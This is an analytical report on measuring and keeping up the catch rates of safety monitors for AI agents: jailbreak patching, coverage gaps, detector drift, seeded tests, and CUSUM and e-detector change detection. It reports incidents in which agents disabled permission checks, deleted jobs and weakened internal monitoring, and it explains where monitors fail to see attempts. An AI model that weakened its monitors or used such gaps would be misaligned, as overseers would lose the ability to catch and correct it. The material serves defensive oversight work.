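|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Someone shares a jailbreak that cuts evasion to 10 days | 40 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| People replace the best-guarded requests | 55 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.56 |

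The shared jailbreak makes the uplift nearly five times as large. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working throughout deployment, with access to anything attackers could find or buy, and require the developer to bring rising risk back under control within a month. In their simulation of a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took about three months to cross the acceptable limit, because new projects take time to finish.

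That delay depends on the kind of harm. An agent with access to a payment system could complete a fraudulent transfer in minutes, so the operator would not have a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms to future work. Their simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak does not affect how many attempts occur or when. This is doubtful, given the surge in attacks after software vulnerabilities are disclosed.

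Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. The last row of the table gives an example where they don't. Suppose 20 of the 60 requests account for 80 of the 90 days spent evading safeguards, and people can get those answers elsewhere in 25 days. The other 40 requests take 20 days plus 10 days of evasion, so the project takes 55 days instead of 120, and the uplift is 3.5 times the original estimate. Such substitution is plausible because AISI found that safeguards vary even within one category of misuse, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

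Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. For example, they let the red team rephrase requests and start with the easiest, which real attackers may not be able to do. This accounts for the order of requests, but the list of requests is still fixed. A stricter test would give the red team the harmful goal and let it choose what to ask.

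They also assume that people gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. But someone who expects a patch tomorrow has a reason to ask everything today and use the answers later, so even one exposed day could be enough.

### Can patching get ahead?

Repeated patching may instead slow attackers down. If the easiest attacks are found first and each patch permanently removes one, the next will take longer to find. Suppose the average gap in the original model grows by 20% with every patch. After five patches, the gap would be 149 days, the exposed share would be 9%, and the average success rate would have fallen from 16% to 10%. AISI's seven-hour result fits this account, since AISI credits the gains partly to developers finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. But those developers also added new layers of defence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of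 patching.

Changing the system often may also help. *Moving Targets* compared rapid releases of the Firefox browser with slower-changing versions of the same software. The rapid releases did not have more reported vulnerabilities, and attackers needed time to learn the new code. This agrees with the honeymoon finding and suggests that an operator can make a system somewhat unfamiliar to attackers again by changing its defences.

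The benefit of patching depends on how many weaknesses remain. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that fixing a flaw no attacker would have found achieves nothing, and may help attackers by revealing that the flaw exists. The study uses duplicate reports about the Chromium and Firefox browsers to estimate how often a second person finds the same flaw. An agent's operator could do something similar with two independent red teams. If one finds 20 working attacks, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy attacks.

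An operator will need a long time to tell from its own record whether the gaps are growing or shrinking. A 75-day cycle gives about five discoveries a year. If five gaps average 60 days and discoveries occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 29 to 185 days. With 15 days to patch, the exposed share could be anywhere from 34% down to 7.5%, and the average success rate from 24% down to 9%, even if attackers never time their attempts to the exposed periods.

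## Keeping the catch rate current as monitors age, are retrained or lose coverage

Attackers who improve their methods still have to get past the monitor, and the share of attempts it stops can also change after deployment. An operator can keep this catch rate up to date more easily by splitting it into three factors:

catch rate = coverage × detection × timely response.

Detection is the probability that the monitor flags an attempt in activity it sees. Timely response is the probability that a flag leads a person or an automatic control to stop the attempt before it causes harm. If attempts are not spread evenly over the agent's activity, coverage has to be the share of attempts that the monitor sees, rather than of all activity.

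If a monitor covers 80% of attempts and detects 99% of those it covers, it catches at most 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% of all attempts, and only if every response comes in time. Testing detection alone would give a miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is at least 20.8%.

The example agent's 95% catch rate could come from 98% coverage, 98% detection and 99% timely response. If coverage then fell to 80%, the catch rate would drop to 77.6% and the hazard would be about 4.5 times as high. Even a perfect detector would raise the catch rate only to 79.2%, so an operator who always responds by improving the detector may be working on the wrong factor.

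The share of attempts caught in time can fall even if the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer reads alerts once a day and an attempt takes six hours to cause harm. If attempts start at random times, the reviewer sees a quarter of them before they cause harm. If a faster agent needs only three hours, the reviewer sees an eighth of them in time.

Detection often has several stages, such as a model that flags transcripts, a filter that removes false alarms and a person who reads what is left. If these stages correctly identify 95%, 90% and 90% of the real attempts that reach them, together they detect only 77%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines monitors that read records of activity after the event. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those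 transcripts reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review. An evaluator needs both figures to assess coverage and detection across all the stages.

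### How coverage changes

Anthropic published some coverage figures for its own staff's use of its models in a risk report in August 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates at which two offline monitors sample this traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
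| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A single coverage figure for all this traffic would hide differences of several thousandfold, and it would change whenever staff moved work from one kind of software to another. If 60% of activity is in fully monitored software and 40% is in software sampled at 0.2%, coverage is about 60%. Moving a third of the monitored work to the sampled software would lower coverage to about 40%. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in the software sampled at 0.2%.

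When a monitor samples traffic, its chance of seeing an attempt depends on how many calls the attempt takes. If it samples each call independently at 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one call from an attempt that takes 100. At a 25% sampling rate, that chance is 94% for an attempt that takes only ten calls. But reading one call may not be enough to recognise the attempt, particularly if each step looks ordinary.

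Part of Anthropic's case for low risk, as the blogger thezvi summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that a model would have to plan harm so often before succeeding that a monitor would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because the dangerous kind of misalignment might look like the lesser kinds that companies already detect and tolerate. The argument also doesn't show that the monitor would catch most attempts. If a model makes 350 one-call attempts and the monitor samples 0.2% of calls, there is a 50% chance that the monitor reads at least one, but it misses about 349 of them. That may be enough for a developer to discover a slow campaign of sabotage, but it does little against harm that takes only one attempt.

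Some activity may have no coverage at all. In one incident from the August report, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched others with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned about the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the bypass of permission checks, but offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

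Coverage can also improve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. If coverage rises from 20% to 80% and nothing else changes, the monitor will flag four times as many attempts, and an operator could easily mistake this for a rise in the attempt rate.

Searches of old records can have gaps too. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. When Anthropic examined these in August, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and so was detected too late to count towards the catch rate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

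An agent may also reduce the coverage of its own activity. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. If agents weaken monitoring in the sessions where they attempt harm, average coverage will overstate the share of attempts that the monitor covers.

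### A gap that was there from the start

The largest coverage failure in Anthropic's August report involved blocking classifiers, which stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records of flagged conversations to review.

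Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. In it, Anthropic rated the risk in this area as very low and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating to low. According to the security blogger, this revision concerns known chemical and biological weapons, not novel ones.

The February estimate was already wrong when Anthropic made it, because coverage of the contractors' traffic was zero. Repeating the classifiers' tests would not have exposed the problem, since those tests measure only detection. The effect on the overall catch rate depends on how many attempts went through the platforms. If a tenth of them did, a classifier with 99% detection and full coverage elsewhere would have caught at most 89.1% of all attempts. Anthropic restored the coverage in April, so the later revision to the rating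 corrected an earlier mistake rather than recording a new decline.

The August report also raised the separate rating for misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web reports that this change reflected uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An evaluator who treated the two revisions as one upward trend would be mixing an old coverage error with new doubts about how models behave.

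After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message from the affected period. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

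The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378 red-team transcripts, because staff read only 30 of them. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. This matters because Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been sufficient. That person's transcripts would have been among those that staff only sampled.

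The lack of logged flags could have revealed the problem earlier. Red-teamers were asking for harmful content, so a working classifier should have recorded some flags every month. Zero flags from such traffic is a reason to check whether the monitor is running.

Anthropic concluded that similar gaps it didn't know about were now more likely. An evaluator can include that possibility in the estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fifth of attempts fall outside the monitor's coverage. The expected catch rate then falls from 95% to 93.1%, and the expected miss rate rises from 5% to 6.9%.

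### How a fixed detector aged

Detection can fall even with full coverage, because attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured this on chat data from February to December 2023. Their collection has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from three sources:

- They simulated about 3,000 jailbreak messages from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The team took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of the site and drew ten a day at random, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising total.
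- About 900 more came from online communities such as Discord and Reddit, after the team had relabelled them by hand.
- The harmless messages came from WildChat, which Williams and colleagues also used.

Most of the jailbreaks were templates with a blank for the harmful request. The team filled each blank with a different request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

A detector was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages.

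The increase is large, but the starting rate is too uncertain to support a precise growth rate. The collection has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 0.2% miss rate is about one missed message. Taken literally, the two figures give continuous growth of about 37% a month, far above the 6% in the drifting example. If the true starting rate were 1%, growth would be 19% a month.

The miss rate may also have risen quickly at first and then levelled off. Over the nine months, the unchanged detector missed an average of 4.2%, with a margin of about two percentage points. The average would have been 1.6% if the rate had grown exponentially from 0.2% to 5.5%, and 2.9% if it had grown linearly. An evaluator who fitted an exponential curve to the first and last values would therefore probably underestimate the misses in between and forecast too steep a rise afterwards.

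### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the new messages, and the team added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. This cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless messages wrongly flagged in both cases. Retraining on human labels for every message did no better.

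The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new variant resembles known attacks and the detector recognises 97 of every 100 examples, the next training set labels 97 of them correctly and three incorrectly. A detector trained on that set learns the variant well and is ready for the next one.

Retraining could instead make the detector worse at catching an unfamiliar attack. If it recognises only ten of 100 examples, the other 90 enter the training data labelled as harmless, which may teach it to ignore the attack more reliably. The team tested the retrained detector on unfamiliar attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text which makes a model comply with harmful requests. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG ones. The team did not then retrain the detector on these attacks,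 so the experiment does not show that further retraining would make it worse.

Self-labelling also worked poorly when the detector started with too little data, was retrained infrequently or was less adaptable. The table shows miss rates when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Unless otherwise stated, the team trained a three-billion-parameter model on a month of human labels and then retrained it weekly.

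| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Retrained only on the half of the data it was least sure about | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not given |
| Only the final classifying layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
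| Smaller model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In four of the six set-ups, retraining the detector on its own labels did worse than leaving it alone. Some of these differences are small, and the team repeated only the standard experiment, in which the unchanged detector's result varied by about two points. The advantage of human labels over the detector's own is clearer. It was more than two percentage points in every set-up where self-labelling did badly and the team tried both. An operator who saves money by retraining less often, or on less data, may therefore lose most of the benefit without noticing. The operator can't detect the problem from the detector's own labels, because they contain the same mistakes.

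Piet and colleagues propose a second system to catch new kinds of attack by testing what a prompt does. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. This system caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks that had produced harmful answers. However, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks in the main collection, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%.

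This second system can start only after a harmful answer has been produced, so it does little to help people respond in time when an attack is first used. It is more useful for finding examples that people can label and add to the detector's training data. The retrained detector's misses led to a harmful answer 57% of the time, and the second system could detect three quarters of those cases.

None of these miss rates can go directly into an agent's risk estimate. The study covers attacks in a single chat message, whereas an agent may receive an attack through a document or spread a harmful action over hundreds of steps. It also covers only outsiders' attempts, not harmful actions that the agent itself starts. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor design attacks to evade it, so the rise to 5.5% doesn't include the effect of deliberate evasion. The simulated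 attacks also follow website votes, which may differ from real use, and each attack enters the data only on the day its vote total peaked. The study does show that a detector with excellent initial results can become much worse within months, even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

### Thresholds and rare attempts

Retraining can lower detection of old attacks while improving it on new ones. Suppose a new attack makes up 20% of attempts, and the monitor catches 10% of these and 98% of the rest, for an overall rate of 80.4%. After retraining, it catches 90% of the new attack but only 93% of the rest, so the overall rate rises to 92.4%. If the new attack later shrinks to 2% of attempts, the retrained monitor catches 92.9% of all attempts, whereas the old one would have caught 96.2%. Piet and colleagues reduced this danger by also retraining on all the earlier data, but their training set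 grew every week, and they expect this growth to become a problem over several years.

An operator can also change detection by moving the alarm threshold. If the example agent's monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a month. Cutting that rate to 0.1% leaves about 100, which is far easier for reviewers to handle, but the monitor will miss more attempts. In the jailbreak study, the same change raised the average miss rate from 2.0% to 4.2% for the unchanged detector, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% for the detector retrained weekly. A stricter threshold may therefore add more misses as a monitor ages, so the operator should measure the effect again each time it changes the threshold.

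Even with 100 false alarms a month, about 99% of alarms will be false if the agent makes only one real attempt in that time, and a reviewer who reads them all may start to dismiss them quickly. If reviewers recognise 80% of the real attempts that reach them, a monitor that flags 99% of attempts has an effective detection rate of 79%. The 80% figure could be optimistic, because few testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected the dangerous command. However, those testers were approving commands during their own work, which differs from reviewing alerts.

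More work for the agent means more alerts to review. Anthropic's internal monitoring sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review. If that number grew by 8% a month, like the workload in the drifting example, it would reach about 131 after a year. Researchers with time for only 50 would read 38%. The operator could keep up by hiring reviewers or making the filter stricter, but a stricter filter discards more real attempts along with the false alarms.

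### When the monitored model changes

A monitor may also perform worse because the model it checks has changed. Suppose a company deploys a new model every three months, and its monitor detects 90% of attempts in the first month and 98% in the next two, after an update. Average detection is 95.3%, so the monitor misses 4.7% of the attempts it checks. An evaluator who always tests just before the next release would measure 98% every time and report a miss rate of 2%, less than half the true average.

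Anthropic's own monitoring had a gap of this kind between models. One of its two internal monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, although the company was already using Mythos Preview and later models. thezvi describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles. A weaker model can still recognise many harmful actions by a stronger one, so the gap alone doesn't show that detection fell. But a catch rate measured on the older model's transcripts would not show how well the monitor works on the newer model's. Piet and colleagues note that a separate detector can be retrained much faster than the model it protects, so an operator can shorten the delay if someone promptly collects and labels examples from the new model.

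The new model may also reveal less to the monitor. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In Anthropic's earlier sabotage tests, the monitor caught Opus 4 because the model kept mentioning its secret task there. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave such mentions out.

Anthropic found that it had mistakenly exposed this reasoning to the reward calculation during several training runs. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights. thezvi treats these figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all sources of the error, then found more. According to thezvi,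 Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors, although it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model reaches its answers.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought significantly lowers confidence that its reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. The share of episodes affected does not show how much detection fell, since even a small share could have a large effect or almost none. To estimate the drop, an evaluator has to test the monitor on the new model both with and without access to the reasoning.

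Suppose those tests show 98% detection when the model's reasoning reveals the attempt and 70% when the monitor must rely on the actions alone. If the old model's reasoning revealed 95% of its attempts, overall detection was 96.6%. If the new model's reasoning reveals 60%, detection falls to 86.8%. The share of attempts that the monitor sees but misses nearly quadruples, from 3.4% to 13.2%, although its software and coverage have not changed.

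## Measuring the parameters in use and detecting a change

An operator can't tell from the number of alerts whether a monitor's catch rate has changed. A monitor that catches 95% of 100 attempts in a month raises 95 alerts, as does one that catches 50% of 190 attempts. But missed attempts rise from 5 to 95, and if 20% of those succeed, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 19 a month. A change in the number of alerts is also ambiguous. If alerts fall from 95 to 60, attackers may have made about 63 attempts while the catch rate stayed at 95%, or they may have made 100 attempts while the catch rate fell to 60%.

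The operator needs evidence from outside the monitor's own alerts to tell these cases apart. This evidence can come from random audits, seeded tests (harmless, known test cases placed in live traffic) or a second monitor. The table shows what each would reveal on average. The agent has 1,000 opportunities a month, staff audit a fifth of them, and the second monitor catches 60% of attempts whether or not the first one does.

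| | Catch rate 95% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 190 |
| Alerts from the main monitor | 95 | 95 |
| Missed attempts | 5 | 95 |
| Missed attempts found by the audit | 1 | 19 |
| Seeded tests caught, out of 200 | 190 | 100 |
| Attempts caught by the second monitor | 60 | 114 |
| Attempts caught by both monitors | 57 | 57 |

### Random audits

In a random audit, staff read a random sample of the agent's work, whether or not the monitor flagged it. If they read a fifth of the risky tasks and find 19 missed attempts, the best estimate is 95 missed attempts in total. Allowing for sampling error, the monitor's catch rate is then between about 40% and 60%. If they find only one missed attempt, the catch rate is between about 79% and nearly 100%. The audit can therefore distinguish the two cases in the table, but it wouldn't detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90%.

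Staff find far more missed attempts by sampling from risky tasks than from all tasks. If they read 2,000 of all 100,000 tasks, they would find 1.9 of the 95 missed attempts on average, with a 15% chance of finding none. But an audit of risky tasks can't find missed attempts in tasks that the classifier fails to pick out. It also provides little information about an agent that rarely faces an attempt. The original example agent has one attempt a month and a monitor that misses 5%, so staff who read every risky task for a year would find 0.6 missed attempts on average.

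Audits also depend on the reader recognising attempts. If a reader wrongly labels 1% of harmless tasks as attempts, an audit of 200 tasks produces about two false findings, twice the number of real ones in the better case. Subtle attempts may get past the reader for the same reason they got past the monitor. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, correct labels for live data are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Workshop participants also reported a lack of high-quality reference data.

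An audit drawn from the logs can't cover activity that nobody logged, such as the contractors' conversations that Anthropic's classifiers missed. The operator has to compare the logs with an independent record, such as the computing bill or the bank's list of payments received.

### Seeded tests

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. *Threat image projection* inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that the system records the screener's decisions, from which the airport can calculate a detection rate. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the systems then entering US airports could also show an entire fictional bag. These systems stored each screener's responses for download every three months so aviation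 officials could judge performance.

For an AI agent, a seeded test might be a fraudulent invoice that asks for payment into an account the operator secretly owns. The operator knows how many tests it placed, so the share caught directly estimates the catch rate. The operator can then use that rate to estimate the number of real attempts from the number of alerts. If the monitor catches 95% of the tests, 95 alerts from real attempts imply 100 attempts, but if it catches only 50%, the same 95 alerts imply 190.

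A test can measure only the parts of the catch rate that come after the point where it enters the system. A weapon image projected onto an X-ray scan tests the screener, but not whether every passenger goes through the X-ray. Similarly, a test transcript sent straight to the monitor measures detection but not coverage. To measure the full catch rate, the operator must place the test in the agent's ordinary work and record whether somebody stops the action in time.

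*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, because a few tests give only a rough estimate. For example, a screener who catches nine of ten images could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The paper also recommends using a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find, and accounting for each image's difficulty, which depends on factors such as the viewing angle and how cluttered the bag is. An agent's operator could similarly record results separately for short and long tasks, then weight them by each group's share of attempts.

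Seeded tests overstate the catch rate if the monitor or its reviewers can recognise them. Suppose reviewers recognise 40% of the tests, perhaps because they all use the same dummy account, and catch all of these. If they catch 80% of the rest, the measured catch rate is 88%, and the miss rate appears to be 12% when it is 20%. An operator can check for this by asking a person or a model to pick out the tests from real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated sessions. If the guesses are no better than chance, the tests are probably hard to recognise.

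Old tests cause a similar error. In the earlier example, where a new attack made up 20% of attempts, the monitor caught 98% of familiar attacks but only 80.4% of all attempts. An operator whose tests all predated the new attack would keep measuring 98%. Retraining the monitor on past tests makes the error worse, because its score on those tests can rise without it getting better at catching other attacks. The operator should therefore add some new tests each month and keep them out of the training data. A small fixed set is still useful, because a lower score on identical tests shows that the monitoring itself has changed.

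Testing can also change how people perform. Screeners find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, and projected images make threats appear more often. The same could happen to someone who reviews an agent's alerts. With 100 false alarms and one real attempt a month, about 1% of alerts are real. If the reviewer also receives 190 seeded tests, about two thirds of alerts are either real attempts or tests, and the reviewer will probably read them more carefully. The measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue at that frequency.

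### Comparing two monitors

When two monitors check the same activity, we can estimate each one's catch rate from the attempts the other catches. In the table, the first monitor catches 57 of the 60 attempts that the second catches in the better case, or 95%, and 57 of 114 in the worse case, or 50%. The first monitor catches 95 attempts in total in both cases, so the formula from the earlier example of two red teams puts the total number of attempts at 95 × 60 / 57 = 100 in the better case and 95 × 114 / 57 = 190 in the worse. This method is called *capture–recapture*, after its use in counting wild animals.

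The calculation requires that the two monitors' misses are independent, but in practice the same attempts are probably easy for both to catch. Suppose there are 100 blatant attempts and 100 subtle ones. The first monitor catches 95% of the blatant attempts and 5% of the subtle ones, and the second catches 90% and 10%. Each catches 100 in total, and both catch about 86 of the same attempts. The calculation estimates 116 attempts when there were 200, and it gives the first monitor a catch rate of 86% when the true figure is 50%. Two monitors built on the same model, or trained on the same examples, are especially likely to have this problem. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and another that checks bank records should have fewer misses in common.

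The formula can also overestimate the number of attempts. This happens if one monitor mostly catches fraudulent payments and the other mostly catches data leaks, because few catches will overlap. It also happens if the first monitor blocks attempts before they reach the second, so both have to check the same activity without affecting each other. False alarms inflate the estimate too. If 40 false alarms were counted with the second monitor's 60 real catches, the formula would give 167 attempts instead of 100. Staff therefore have to confirm the alerts before counting them.

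### A step-by-step change detector

These methods give the operator a stream of results, which will vary even if nothing has changed. A monitor with a 95% catch rate misses ten of every 200 seeded tests on average, but it will sometimes miss 14. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for deciding when a run of poor results is strong enough evidence of a decline. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives its formula and notes that it has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change if the operator knows the probabilities before and after the change.

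Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90%. The procedure is:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each miss, add ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, because a miss is twice as likely at the lower catch rate.
3. After each catch, add ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, because a catch is slightly less likely at the lower rate.
4. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold, here ln(10,000) = 9.21.

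About 13 catches cancel one miss. At a 95% catch rate, there are on average 19 catches per miss, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 90% there are only nine, so the score tends to climb. The reset in step 4 stops a long good record from hiding a recent decline. Without it, 1,000 tests at 95% would leave the score at about −17, and later misses would have to make up that deficit before they could trigger an alarm.

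After the catch rate falls to 90%, each test adds on average

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207 nats.

A nat is a unit of evidence on the natural-logarithm scale. Each nat multiplies the odds of the "worse" explanation over the "unchanged" one by about 2.7. Detection requires 9.21 nats, and each test provides 0.0207 nats on average, so detection takes roughly 446 tests. That is about two months at 200 tests a month, or about 22 months at 20 tests a month.

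The figure of 446 is an approximate average that ignores the resets and how far the last miss carries the score past the threshold. Individual delays vary by about 220 tests in either direction, so an operator running 200 tests a month might wait about one month or more than three.

With the same settings, larger falls take far fewer tests to detect, about 97 for a fall to 80% and about 29 for a fall to 50%. But if the catch rate falls only to 93%, the score still tends to go down, so the operator may wait a very long time for an alarm even though the miss rate has risen by 40%.

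A gradual decline can go unnoticed for months. In the drifting example, the miss rate starts at 5% and grows by 6% of its value each month. The score doesn't tend to rise until the miss rate passes about 7.2%, which takes six months. With 200 tests a month, the average evidence reaches the threshold only in month 11, when the miss rate is 9.8%, though chance runs of misses will often trigger the alarm earlier. To detect smaller declines, an operator can run a second CUSUM for a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 7%, but this needs far more tests.

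The detector also depends on the starting rate. Suppose the operator measured 95% before deployment but the true rate was always 92%, a difference within the sampling error of a 200-test evaluation. The score would drift upwards from the first day and reach the threshold after about 1,600 tests, or eight months at 200 a month. The operator might then look for a recent fault even though the original estimate was wrong.

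### How often to test

According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners have not settled how often to monitor. Participants in NIST's three workshops in April and May 2025 asked "Does continuous really mean continuous?", how often they should re-evaluate a system, and whether the schedule should follow the calendar or particular events. They also asked for thresholds that would trigger a review.

The CUSUM calculation gives a partial answer if the operator first decides how long a decline may go unnoticed. The operator needs about 446 tests a month to detect a fall from 95% to 90% within about a month, and about 1,900 a month to detect it within a week. This fall doubles the miss rate, which raises the example agent's hazard from 0.01 to 0.02 a month, so the extra expected harm before the alarm is about 0.02 with 200 tests a month and 0.22 with 20.

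Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for running more tests. Reducing it from ln(10,000) to ln(1,000) shortens the detection delay only from 446 tests to 334, because the delay is roughly proportional to the threshold, but it cuts the guaranteed average time between false alarms to a tenth. This can still be sensible for someone who can run only 20 tests a month, since detection then takes about 17 months instead of 22, and false alarms are still at least 50 months apart on average.

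The workshop participants also described more basic gaps. They lacked standards and trusted tools, and they were often unsure what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. These remarks come from workshop notes, so they don't show how common each problem was, and practice may have changed since. Rao and colleagues also cite a suggestion that useful methods may already exist in other fields under different names. Threat image projection and CUSUM, which dates from the 1950s, are examples.

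### E-detectors and their guarantee

An operator usually sets a change detector's threshold with historical data or simulations of normal operation. A new agent may have neither, and its normal catch rate may vary from month to month. Shin and colleagues designed *e-detectors* to limit false alarms in such cases. An e-detector is a running score that is never negative. As long as no change has occurred, its expected value must be no more than the expected number of tests so far, at whatever point the operator stops.

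One version works like a series of bets with play money. Before each test, the operator stakes one new dollar on the claim that the monitor has got worse, and also leaves all earlier winnings on the table. A miss doubles the total, and a catch cuts it by 5.3%. If the catch rate is 95%, the bets are fair, because

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

and if it is higher, they lose money on average. The expected total after *n* tests is therefore at most *n* dollars. In symbols, the total is

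Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₙ is 2 after a miss and 0.947 after a catch.

Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches $10,000. At a false alarm, the total is at least $10,000, but its expected value in dollars can't exceed the expected number of tests run by then. A false alarm therefore takes at least 10,000 tests on average, which is 50 months at 200 tests a month.

This version is called *e-SR*, after the older Shiryaev–Roberts method. It adds up all the bets, whereas CUSUM follows only the most successful one. The sum is never smaller than its largest part, so with the same threshold e-SR raises an alarm no later than CUSUM and has the same guarantee. Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR when normal conditions vary.

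The guarantee holds even if the catch rate varies between 95% and 99%, and the tests need not be independent. But it requires that the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, never exceed 5%. If the operator runs ten near-copies of one attack in a row and the monitor misses the first, it will probably miss the others too. The later bets then have odds that are far too favorable, and a single weakness could trigger an alarm even though the overall catch rate has not changed. Choosing each test at random from a large and varied collection reduces this problem.

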